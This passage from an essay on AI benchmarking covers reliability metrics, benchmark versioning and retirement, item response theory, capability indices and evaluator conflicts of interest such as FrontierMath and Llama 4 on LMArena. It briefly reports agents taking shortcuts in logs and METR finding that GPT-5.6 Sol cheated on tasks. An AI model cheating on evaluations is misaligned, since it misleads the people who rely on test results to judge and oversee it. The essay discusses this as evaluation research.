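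The claim that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels also comes only from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now uses both harnesses and explains the difference. Benchmark builders who let developers supply their own scaffolds could do the same, with a separate column for each condition.

### A reporting template

The most relevant official guidance is NIST's AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. Its current version is an initial public draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced on 30 January 2026 with a request for comments by the end of March. The practices are voluntary, and NIST calls them preliminary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group that developed the 12 reliability metrics, goes through them in order.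 This template sets a report on the refund benchmark beside the closest practice in the draft, as Princeton describes it:

| What to report | Refund benchmark (invented) | Closest practice in NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How dependably the agent settles written requests to this shop without staff review | Define the objective (1.1) and qualify claims (3.3) |
| System | Versions of the model and scaffold, provider, prompts, temperature, token limit, dates of the runs | Document the settings (2.1) |
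| Tasks | 100 requests drawn at random from last year's mail, no two from the same customer | Select suitable benchmarks (1.2) |
| Runs | 8 of each request, 800 attempts | Number of trials per item, as a setting |
| Average success | 80%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 85% | Quantify uncertainty (3.1) |
| pass^8 | 49%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 59% | None |
| Results for each request | Successes out of 8 | Consider item-level results (3.2) |
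| Worst errors | No refunds to the wrong customer; the true rate could still be as high as 3% | Worst-case behaviour (1.1) |
| Cost | $0.60 per attempt, $480 in total | Control costs (2.1) |
| Exclusions | No requests left out; 6 attempts timed out and count as failures | Debug the evaluation (2.4) |
| Shortcuts | 3 confirmed in the logs, counted as failures | Release transcripts (3.2) |

The 3% limit in the row for worst errors is based on 100 independent requests, because an agent that didn't pay the wrong customer on the first run of a request may be very unlikely to do so on the next seven. If all 800 attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%.

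The draft's main gap is repeated success, meaning whether an agent completes the same task on every run. It treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University wants NIST to require several runs and to recognise reliability as an objective in its own right, and it is right about agents that work without supervision. The invented agent above averages 80% but settles only 49 of the 100 requests every time, and a report could meet the draft's standards for accuracy without mentioning this.

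The draft recommends publishing transcripts and the results for each request, which is awkward for a secret benchmark. Transcripts contain the requests, and results for each request help a supplier tune its next version. The shop can publish both for the 25 requests it retires each quarter and let an outside auditor see the rest. It can still publish how many requests the agent settled in all eight runs, in seven, in six and so on. These counts are enough to calculate pass^k without revealing which requests the agent failed.

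## Revising and retiring a benchmark

The shop will have to change the version of the refund benchmark that its report describes. Staff will find mistakes in the results it lists as correct, the refund policy will change, and agents may eventually settle nearly every request. The shop should decide how to handle each of these before it publishes any scores, because once agent D leads the table, a change that moves D to second place will look like favouritism even if the change is right.

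### Rules to fix before release

The shop already plans to replace 25 requests every quarter. It could add this rule for everything else:

| Event | Trigger (invented) | Action | Old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Two reviewers agree that a correct result or the grader is wrong | Fix it and regrade every agent's saved attempts | New score replaces the old one, which stays in a public log |
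| Suspension | More than 5 wrong results found in one quarter | Publish nothing until staff have rechecked all 100 requests | Marked "under review" |
| Larger version | The five best agents each settle at least 95 requests in all eight runs, two quarters in a row, and no two can be told apart | Draw 300 new requests from the mail | Kept in a separate table |
| Retirement | A policy change alters more than 20 correct results, or the five best agents average at least 10 points lower on 100 unused requests from the same mail | Stop scoring new agents | Marked "retired", with the date and reason |

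Five agents stuck at 80 would not trigger a new version, because their scores have stagnated and the requests can still measure improvement. When agents do reach the top, the new version under the rule has more requests rather than stranger ones, because a set full of unusual disputes would no longer support the benchmark's claim about ordinary mail. A clean record on 300 different requests supports a claim of 99% success. At $0.60 an attempt, eight runs of all 300 would cost $1,440 per agent.

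A member of the refunds staff, the engineer who runs the harness and someone from outside the shop could apply the rule by majority vote. They should judge a disputed request without knowing which agents it affects.

The rule should also cover when changes take effect. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, held back updates during a run of major model launches to keep the index stable. Delaying new tasks makes sense, but known mistakes should be fixed without delay. The shop could introduce new versions only at the start of a quarter and make corrections at any time.

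If the harness saves the final order database from every attempt, the shop can regrade old agents after a correction without running them again. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis regraded all its models on CritPt v2, a set of physics research problems, after the problems' authors improved the grading. It had earlier raised a time limit on SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs were counting as failures.

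Every published score should include the benchmark's version number. Artificial Analysis lists the changes in each version and labels dropped tests as superseded or retired. Raschka copies its scores into an online gallery of model designs and names the version whose weights he uses.

### Rerunning old agents and keeping anchor tasks

Regrading doesn't help when the tasks change. The most direct solution is to run old agents on the new tasks, which would cost $120 per agent for 25 replacement requests and eight runs. But suppliers withdraw old models, which can make the agents or the grader unavailable. In the first half of 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace the grading models for two of its tests because the old ones were no longer available.

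Anchor tasks are tasks that appear unchanged in several versions. Since the shop replaces 25 requests a quarter, consecutive sets share 75 requests, but sets a year apart share none. To compare scores over longer periods, the shop could write another 30 requests that never count towards the score and run every agent on them.

Suppose an old agent scored 80% on version 1 and a new agent scores 70% on a harder version 2. On the 30 anchor requests, the old agent settled 24, and the new agent settled the same 24 plus four more. The new agent is probably better despite its lower score. The evidence is weak, though, because if two equally good agents differed on four requests, there would be a one in eight chance that the same agent settled all four.

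The shop should also drop an anchor when it leaks or when a new refund policy changes its correct result. Anchors stay in use longer than any other task, so they have the most chances to leak.

Some benchmarks acquire anchors as they grow, because newer models attempt the older problems too. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes results for 72 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Older models had attempted only 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones had attempted all 1,055. Comparing the models' overall percentages would mix differences in ability with differences between the problem sets. The missing results aren't random, because the models that didn't attempt the later problems are mostly the weaker ones.

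### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, can compare agents that attempted different tasks. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The slope, a, controls how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, every task has the same slope, which is 1 in the example below.

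The formula can be turned around. With a slope of 1, the natural logarithm of an agent's odds of success equals θ − b, so a success rate of 73% means that the agent's ability is 1 above the task's difficulty, and 95% means that it is 3 above. Suppose an old version of the refund benchmark contained a simple request about a cracked kettle, a new version contains a gift-card dispute, and only agent K attempted both:

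| Agent (invented) | Kettle, difficulty 0 | Gift card, difficulty 2 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 73% | not run | 1 |
| J | not run | 73% | 3 |
| K | 95% | 73% | 3 |

Setting the kettle request's difficulty to 0 gives the scale a starting point and makes K's ability 3. K's ability is 1 above the difficulty of the gift-card dispute, so that difficulty is 2. H and J have the same success rate, but J earned it on the harder request, so J has the higher ability. The model predicts that J would settle the kettle request 95% of the time and that H would settle the gift-card dispute 27% of the time. With many agents and tasks, software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

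The comparison of H and J depends entirely on K. If K's supplier had trained it on gift cards and K settled 88% of those disputes, the gift-card request would appear to have a difficulty of only 1, and J's lead over H would shrink from 2 to 1. A real comparison needs many shared agents or tasks, so that one agent's special skill matters less.

Saturation also weakens the estimates. An agent that never fails has no finite ability estimate in this model, because any sufficiently high number would fit the data. Near the top, small differences in score become large differences in estimated ability. Going from 97% to 99% raises the estimate 14 times as much as going from 50% to 52%, and a single result wrongly marked correct can produce or hide a gain of that size. *A benchmark is a sensor* argues more generally that questions of similar difficulty measure precisely only within a narrow range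 of ability. Spreading the same number of questions over a wider range covers more AI models but measures each less precisely.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* estimated the difficulty of individual questions, but the ECI treats a benchmark's overall score as the result to explain. Epoch AI gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

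benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. An old model with scores only on easy tests and a new model with scores only on hard ones can still share a scale if other models connect the two groups of tests, directly or through a chain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the resulting history to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

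The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that Epoch AI may revisit those two points. Anyone quoting an ECI score should therefore give the date of the table it came from.

A saturated benchmark still helps the ECI place older and weaker models, but it does little to rank the newest ones, whose order then depends on the tests they still fail. The ECI has no maximum score, but if leading models reached the ceiling of all 41 benchmarks, any scores it gave them would reflect noise, errors in the answer keys and the assumed shape of the curve.

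The index also compresses a model's abilities into one number. According to the FAQ, a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which a single difficulty scale can't easily represent. It tries four separate skills instead. Using more skills describes a model better, but each skill needs its own unsaturated tests.

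The ECI doesn't measure reliability either, because it uses only the benchmarks' overall scores. The refund shop could use the index to decide which new models to test, but not which ones may issue refunds.

### How GPT-6 Astra fell from 61 to 53

Artificial Analysis's index is a weighted average of test scores, so its scale changes whenever a test does. In September 2026 it went through two new versions within days. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two tests of office work and long documents. Artificial Analysis then released version 4.3, which moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to the harder 4.0 and replaced a banking test with a broader one of business software. The models themselves had not changed:

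| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | – | 51 |

TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the figures for Fable and Astra on the first two versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the 63 for Opus when launching version 4.1.1 in August.

Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, Astra lost 8 points, Opus 12 and Fable 13, so no fixed adjustment converts an old score to the new scale. The order also changed, with Opus 2 points ahead of Astra on version 4.1.1 and 2 behind on version 4.3. Neither result is wrong, because the two versions weight different kinds of work. A buyer who needs an agent for terminal work might prefer version 4.3, which includes the new Terminal-Bench, where Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%.

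Scores can also change on a test that keeps its name. In the version 4.2 results, Astra passed every criterion on 33.2% of attempts at GDP.pdf, the long-document test. Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 31%. The index's change log shows that the handling of page images changed between the two results, which may explain the drop.

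The index had shifted even further in January, when version 4.0 replaced three older tests and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. A chart that joined the two versions would make AI appear to get much worse overnight. Artificial Analysis handled the change properly by also publishing new scores for older models, so readers can compare models within one version. Most of the confusion comes from people who quote a score without its version number.

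### The limit of METR's task suite

METR designed its time horizons partly to avoid this problem. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to complete it. The tasks range from questions that take seconds to software projects that take many hours, so GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 can appear on one scale.

But the scale can't reliably measure beyond its longest tasks. Just 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and the hardest take about 30, according to Lee. If an agent completes four of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. There is then almost no data to show where the curve falls to 50%. Saturated scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together near the maximum, but on METR's the upper limit of the confidence interval rises sharply. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from hours to days and why METR calls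 values above 16 hours unreliable.

Longer tasks would extend the scale, but METR has to pay people to do them. Lee estimated that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Few experienced programmers can take four weeks away from their jobs, and one person's time is a poor estimate of how long others would need. In April 2026 Lee thought tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep the measure useful for at least a couple of years. He assumed horizons double every six or seven months, and if they double faster, the measure will stop being useful sooner.

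The more open-ended tasks METR added in November 2026 are also harder to grade, because staff, rather than a program, have to judge whether an AI-designed evaluation is useful.

MirrorCode, the benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, keeps the grading automatic. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski explained that the same task can range from a ten-line program to one as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. But nobody has timed people on these tasks, and his estimate that one would take a programmer several weeks is a guess. MirrorCode can therefore measure what sizes of program an agent can rebuild, but it can't extend METR's scale in human hours. It also covers only work with an exact specification, which Lee notes is unlike many workplace tasks.

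### Second uses for a saturated benchmark

A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still be used as a regression test, a set of tasks that a system already handles, rerun after every update to catch new faults. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its index in June 2026 but still runs it on new models. Contamination matters less for this use because a new failure deserves attention even though a pass may only show that the model remembers the answer.

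Suppose the shop's agent settles each of the 100 requests 99% of the time and its supplier updates the model. The shop could investigate any request that the new version fails in three or more of eight runs. If the agent's reliability hasn't changed, there is only about a 0.5% chance that even one of the 100 requests will fail that often. The shop should also watch the total number of failures, because a slight decline on every request might not make any single one fail three times.

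The saturated benchmark can also become a reliability test, with the last few failures as the object of study. The builder runs the old tasks repeatedly and reports a score such as pass^k. Artificial Analysis already scores AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 analysis tasks, by pass^5. After eight runs by each of five leading agents, the failures on the refund benchmark might fall into these patterns:

| Pattern (invented) | Likely explanation | Next step |
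|---|---|---|
| All five agents always reach the same result, which differs from the recorded one | The recorded result is wrong | Have staff work it out again |
| All five fail with different results | The request is ambiguous or very hard | Check the wording, then the policy |
| One agent fails every run and the others pass | That agent misunderstands something | Look for similar requests |
| One agent fails one run in eight | An occasional mistake | Run the request 100 more times |

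The extra 100 runs would cost $60. They are worth it because one failure in eight runs is consistent with a true failure rate from about 2% to 47%.

Sometimes most of a model's remaining failures come from errors in the answer key. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so Lee puts the highest score a model could legitimately reach at around 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. If it lost the point on every faulty question, those questions account for about two thirds of its recorded failures. A builder would need to check the key before using those failures to learn about the model.

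If the shop finds that an agent's three remaining failures all come from wrong recorded results, it should correct those results and regrade every agent. The agent may then have no failures left, and the shop would need new requests to find out how often the agent fails.

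## When the people who evaluate models also build, fund or sell them

Once the first 100 refund requests become too easy for the agents, someone has to pay $6,000 for the 300 new ones, at $20 each. Suppose agent D's supplier offers the money and asks to see the requests early to help check them. The shop would get a larger benchmark, but rival suppliers would have good reason to distrust it.

In many well-known benchmarks, someone who makes decisions about the test also gains from a particular result. This conflict of interest doesn't show that anybody has cheated, but outsiders need some way to check, because honest and manipulated scores look the same on a leaderboard.

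### What each arrangement can bend

| Arrangement | Example | Choices it can bend most easily |
|---|---|---|
| A developer writes the benchmark | OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified | Tasks, headline metric |
| A developer pays for the benchmark | OpenAI and FrontierMath | Access to the tasks, release date |
| A developer reports its own scores | Most model launches | Scaffold, number of attempts, which results appear |
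| A data company ranks its customers | Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Tasks, graders' preferences |
| A leaderboard earns money from those it ranks | Arena, formerly LMArena | Number of attempts, early access |
| Researchers depend on a developer for access or credits | METR | Release date, what they publish |

Developers who write benchmarks tend to start from work they know. If D's supplier wrote the refund requests, it would probably draw on conversations D had already handled. Those requests would suit D better than its rivals, even if nobody intended this. The supplier might also choose the headline metric, and if D often produces excellent results but is inconsistent, the supplier has little reason to choose pass^8.

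Developers who report their own scores control the scaffold and the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI averaged 4 runs on 477 tasks for o3-mini, while Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later all 500. Anthropic averaged 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, and Google averaged 10 for Gemini 3. Averaging more runs makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it. Changing the tools or turning on reasoning can, and Anthropic made both of those changes at different times.

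Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose two equally good agents, D and E, are tested on ten benchmarks, and both developers have all the results. By chance, D scores higher on about five and E on the others. Each developer can then publish a table of correct results in which its own agent scores higher on every benchmark listed.

Some data companies sell training examples to developers and also rank the developers' models. Scale AI does both, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Cohere were Scale AI's customers while it ranked their models. The rankings could favour customers even if nobody leaks the test questions. If the same experts write a customer's training answers and later judge its model, they may prefer answers that resemble their own.

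To test this, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the experts at two such companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both judges then compared the two copies on 805 new queries:

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
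| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The judges disagree by almost 12 points, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from each judge's bias. If an impartial judge would have preferred Claude's copy 55% of the time, both leaned about 6 points towards their own, but if the figure is 49%, only Claude was biased. Language models are also a rough substitute for a company's expert staff, and Bansal and Maini note that they don't see the effect in the real SEAL rankings.

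Leaderboards that earn money from developers could let paying customers test more versions or learn about new tasks early. Researchers who need a developer's cooperation face a subtler pressure. METR, for example, doesn't take payment for evaluating models, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator may soften or delay an unwelcome result, even if nobody asks it to, because publishing it could mean a longer wait for access to the next model.

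### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of new, unpublished problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved slightly more than 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4. The same day, Epoch AI first disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the funding. A contractor complained publicly, and Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said the contract had prevented the institute from disclosing the arrangement earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

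Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and it had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders before agreeing to work with OpenAI.

In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One commenter told him to get that in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

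Epoch AI intended to check such claims with the held-out set, but the set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

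In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's 25% from December was wrong, because OpenAI had tested a different model with more computing time per problem, and the set of problems had since changed. But for four months, the only published score had come from the company that owned the problems.

Even a finished held-out set of 50 problems would detect only a large advantage. If a model scores about 25% on the 250 problems its developer can see, it would have to score roughly 13 points lower on the other 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The check would probably miss a 5-point increase caused by access.

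There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the benchmark itself was useful, so Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The stronger criticism is that the deal was secret, so mathematicians couldn't choose whether to work on an OpenAI project, and readers of the o3 announcement had no reason until that day to ask who could see the answers.

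Access to the problems can also help a developer that doesn't train on them. A developer that can score every version of its model on 250 problems can keep the version that does best. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't cover this use.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on pairs of anonymous answers. When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised second place on this leaderboard. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one people could download. The downloadable version later entered in 32nd place.

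LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta said it regularly experiments with different versions, and denied training on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft quote him as adding that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

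In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of the same month, Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before the release. In their simulations, testing 20 versions raised the best one's expected score by about 50 points, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). A model with a 50-point lead over another on the leaderboard should win about 57% of their contests.

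LMArena disputed the charge of unfairness. It argued that any developer could test versions before release, and that a developer that chose to test more versions wasn't harming those that tested fewer. It also considered the tests useful because they help developers learn what people prefer. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, a developer whose models LMArena also ranked, so they had an interest in the dispute too.

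The two sides were partly arguing about different advantages. If all 27 versions are equally good, the highest score is mostly luck, and it will fall as the released version collects new votes. LMArena can correct that by continuing to collect votes or by discarding those from before the release. If one version pleases voters more, for instance because it writes longer and friendlier answers, its lead will last no matter how many votes are collected. A company with the money to build 27 versions is more likely to find such a version.

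Meta fell from second place to 32nd because it had submitted one model and released another, so neither advantage explains the drop. A leaderboard can prevent this mismatch by ranking only versions that customers can use.

### OpenAI and SWE-bench

OpenAI has at different times selected the tasks for a coding benchmark, reported its own scores on it and argued that others should stop using it:

| Date | What OpenAI did | How this could have served the company |
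|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o's best score was twice as high as on the original |
| 2025 | Reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks | Leaving out tasks can raise a score |
| February 2026 | Stopped reporting scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro | Anthropic held the record, about a point ahead of OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro | It released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day |

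OpenAI gave a technical reason for each decision. Its reviewers removed tasks they considered unfair, it could not run 23 others because of infrastructure problems, and its two audits found that many of the remaining tasks were broken. The last column shows only that each decision could also have been convenient for OpenAI. By then, one of OpenAI's competitors partly owned Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro.

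The details of the first audit make a purely selfish explanation less likely. OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 had memorised parts of the benchmark, which reflects poorly on the model. It also gave examples of unfair tests that anyone can check, because the tasks are public, and whether a test is unfair doesn't depend on who reported it.

OpenAI's choice of tasks is still a reason to want an outside auditor. For its first audit, it chose tasks that its model o3 often failed. If it had repaired those tasks and kept the benchmark, scores would have risen most for models that fail the same tasks as o3, which are probably OpenAI's own. An outside auditor would have started with tasks that several developers' models failed and added a random sample of the rest.

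### What developers choose to show

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted the benchmarks that 11 developers cited in 2025. They covered 139 model releases by companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, as well as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. For each release, they read the main announcement and recorded every benchmark it mentioned. They found at least one benchmark in 112 of the releases and 231 different benchmarks in total:

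| Benchmarks | Number | Share of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by only one developer | 146 | 63.2% |
| Cited in only one release | 89 | 38.5% |
| Made at least partly by a developer that tested its own model on them | 36 | 15.6% |

The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements the researchers analysed, and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time. Someone comparing two new models will therefore often find few scores that both developers have published.

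OpenAI made 10 of the 36 in-house benchmarks. Baack and colleagues also report that 19 of the 36 (52.8%) came out in 2025, and they see a growing trend. At least one of their dates is wrong. They list SWE-bench Verified under 2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2024. With only 36 benchmarks, each such error changes the percentage by almost 3 points.

Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of the authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks dated 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Announcements also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements citing it presented it as a programming benchmark. Others used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

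Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. Their counts are consistent with that explanation, but some of the fragmentation would exist even if every developer reported every applicable result. The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and a programming test doesn't apply to a video model.

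The study also can't show how selectively developers reported their results, because it counts only what they published. A company that ran 30 benchmarks and published its ten best results would look the same in this data as one that ran only ten. To tell them apart, researchers would need a list of every test each company ran, preferably recorded before it saw the results. The study does show that developers have a lot of freedom to choose which results to publish, but not how much they gain from it.

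Evidence that a benchmark is faulty doesn't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report. Almost half the year remained and the benchmark was still gaining popularity, so the criticism may have discouraged some mentions.

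### A simulated market for benchmarks

Some questions about conflicts of interest are hard to study in the real world because researchers can't repeat the same events with a different leaderboard. Dave and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, instead built a simulation with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, the media and 51 groups of customers. It covers 40 simulated months. Language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern the rest.

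Each simulated developer has a true level of skill in six areas, such as coding and safety. Benchmarks weight these areas differently, and so do customers. The researchers compare each benchmark score with the actual satisfaction of the customers who need those skills. All the results come from this simulated market. The 27 versions of Llama 4 and the FrontierMath funding are real examples in the paper that inspired parts of the design.

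In one small simulated experiment, the evaluator became a company that charged developers for each submission, published the best of up to ten, and gave paying developers early information about new benchmarks. The gap between scores and customer satisfaction grew in both runs with language models, by 0.011 and 0.008. For comparison, most skills in the simulation start between 0.25 and 0.55. Two runs can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

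The simulation's design also largely determines the direction of the effect. Each submission's score includes random error and the leaderboard keeps the highest score, so buying more attempts must raise scores on average. The simulation doesn't show whether paid leaderboards help large developers dominate the market. Market concentration fell in the two runs with language models and rose in 30 runs with simple rules, but neither change was statistically reliable.

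The main experiment, on hidden tasks, used ten runs with language models for each condition. Moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. All the private benchmarks rewarded a different mix of skills from the public ones, and the gap widened where the new mix gave more credit for skills in which the developers were already strong. For example, a clinical reasoning benchmark gave more credit for general reasoning and less for medical knowledge, where the developers were weaker.

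The researchers chose those mixes themselves, so three in 13 is not an estimate of how often real benchmarks behave this way. But if 20% of the published practice requests involve gift cards and only 5% of the secret ones do, the secret score will make agents that handle gift cards badly look better than they are. The shop should use the same shares in both sets and check them whenever it replaces requests.

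### Reasons to involve developers anyway

A benchmark with no ties to developers would avoid these problems but would often be late or small. Only a developer can give evaluators a model before its release. People outside OpenAI learned how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated because METR tested it in June 2026, before OpenAI released it in July. For dangerous capabilities, a test after release may come too late.

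Developers also see failures that outsiders can't. They have records of millions of conversations and know which tasks their customers abandon. D's supplier may know that its agent mishandles refunds whenever a customer mentions two orders in one message. A shop that writes its requests without asking suppliers could miss the problem.

Benchmarks can also be expensive to build. Maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours writing FrontierCode's 150 tasks. Even at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, that work would cost $300,000. Few university groups can afford that, and Epoch AI's search for another funder shows that willing donors can be hard to find.

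Developers also have a selfish reason to want accurate tests. A company that can't tell whether a new version is better may spend a lot of money on training that doesn't improve its models, and several companies have tied release decisions to tests of dangerous capabilities. These are reasons to measure accurately in private, but not to publish an unflattering result or choose the most informative benchmark for an announcement.

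### Whether developers prefer steady gains to dependability

Developers' involvement plausibly favours benchmarks on which each new model scores visibly higher, because developers can advertise the improvement at every launch. Dependability is harder to advertise because a score like pass^8 is lower than the average score, and because consistency can stay almost unchanged while accuracy rises, as in the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

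The count of benchmarks in 2025 announcements can't be used to test this argument because Baack and colleagues merged different metrics for the same benchmark into one entry. An announcement that gave pass^k would look the same as one that gave the average. Baack and colleagues also report that none of the 231 benchmarks tested resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks a model into following someone else's instructions. Such resistance is part of dependability, but developers often put these results in model cards, the longer technical documents that the study left out.

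Academic benchmarks have much the same weakness. Reuel and colleagues found benchmark builders who had neither repeated their runs nor reported any uncertainty, and many of them worked at universities. Repeated runs cost money and a single average is easier to explain, whoever builds the benchmark.

Companies have also produced some of the best work on dependability. τ-bench, which proposed pass^k, came from researchers at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and Anthropic's guide recommends judging customer-facing agents by their consistency. Firms whose customers complain about mistakes may care more about dependability than firms that mainly compete for attention at launches.

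The evidence is too limited to tell whether developers and independent evaluators differ in which scores they publish. A better test would use benchmarks that have both an average and a repeated-success score, and compare how often each group publishes each one. It would also have to include technical documents, since developers may report the lower score there.

### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Progress by December 2026 |
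|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden funding and access | Biased choices by people who have disclosed them | Common, but mostly voluntary |
| Tasks hidden from funders | Training or tuning on the answers | Influence over what kinds of task the builder writes | In use, including for FrontierMath |
| Recusal and pay that doesn't depend on the result | Direct rewards for a favourable score | The wish to keep a customer | Proposed by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025 |
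| Third-party runs to a common protocol | Convenient scaffolds and numbers of attempts | Special versions sent only for testing | Several evaluators do this with their own protocols |
| Embedded evaluators and outside auditors | Some withholding of internal results | Dependence on the company for access | Promised in September 2026 |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests, and that companies separate the staff who sell training data from those who evaluate models, as banks separate some departments. Disclosure would have prevented much of the FrontierMath dispute if it had come before the mathematicians started work. It helps leaderboard readers less, because they may learn that a conflict exists but can't work out how much to discount the scores.

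To prevent selective reporting, disclosure has to start before the results exist. A developer could publish the list of benchmarks it will run and commit to releasing every score. Leaderboards could also publish how many private model versions each developer tested, so readers would know whether a score was the best of 2 or the best of 27.

The AI Evaluator Forum's proposal comes from third-party evaluators themselves. Dave and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, recusal of anyone with an interest in the result, and limits on payment that depends on the outcome. Fixed payment removes the most obvious temptation, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid for their ratings.

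Pooled funding reduces that pressure. If ten developers and a government each pay a share, none of them can threaten the evaluator by leaving. The rules should also keep funders off the evaluator's board.

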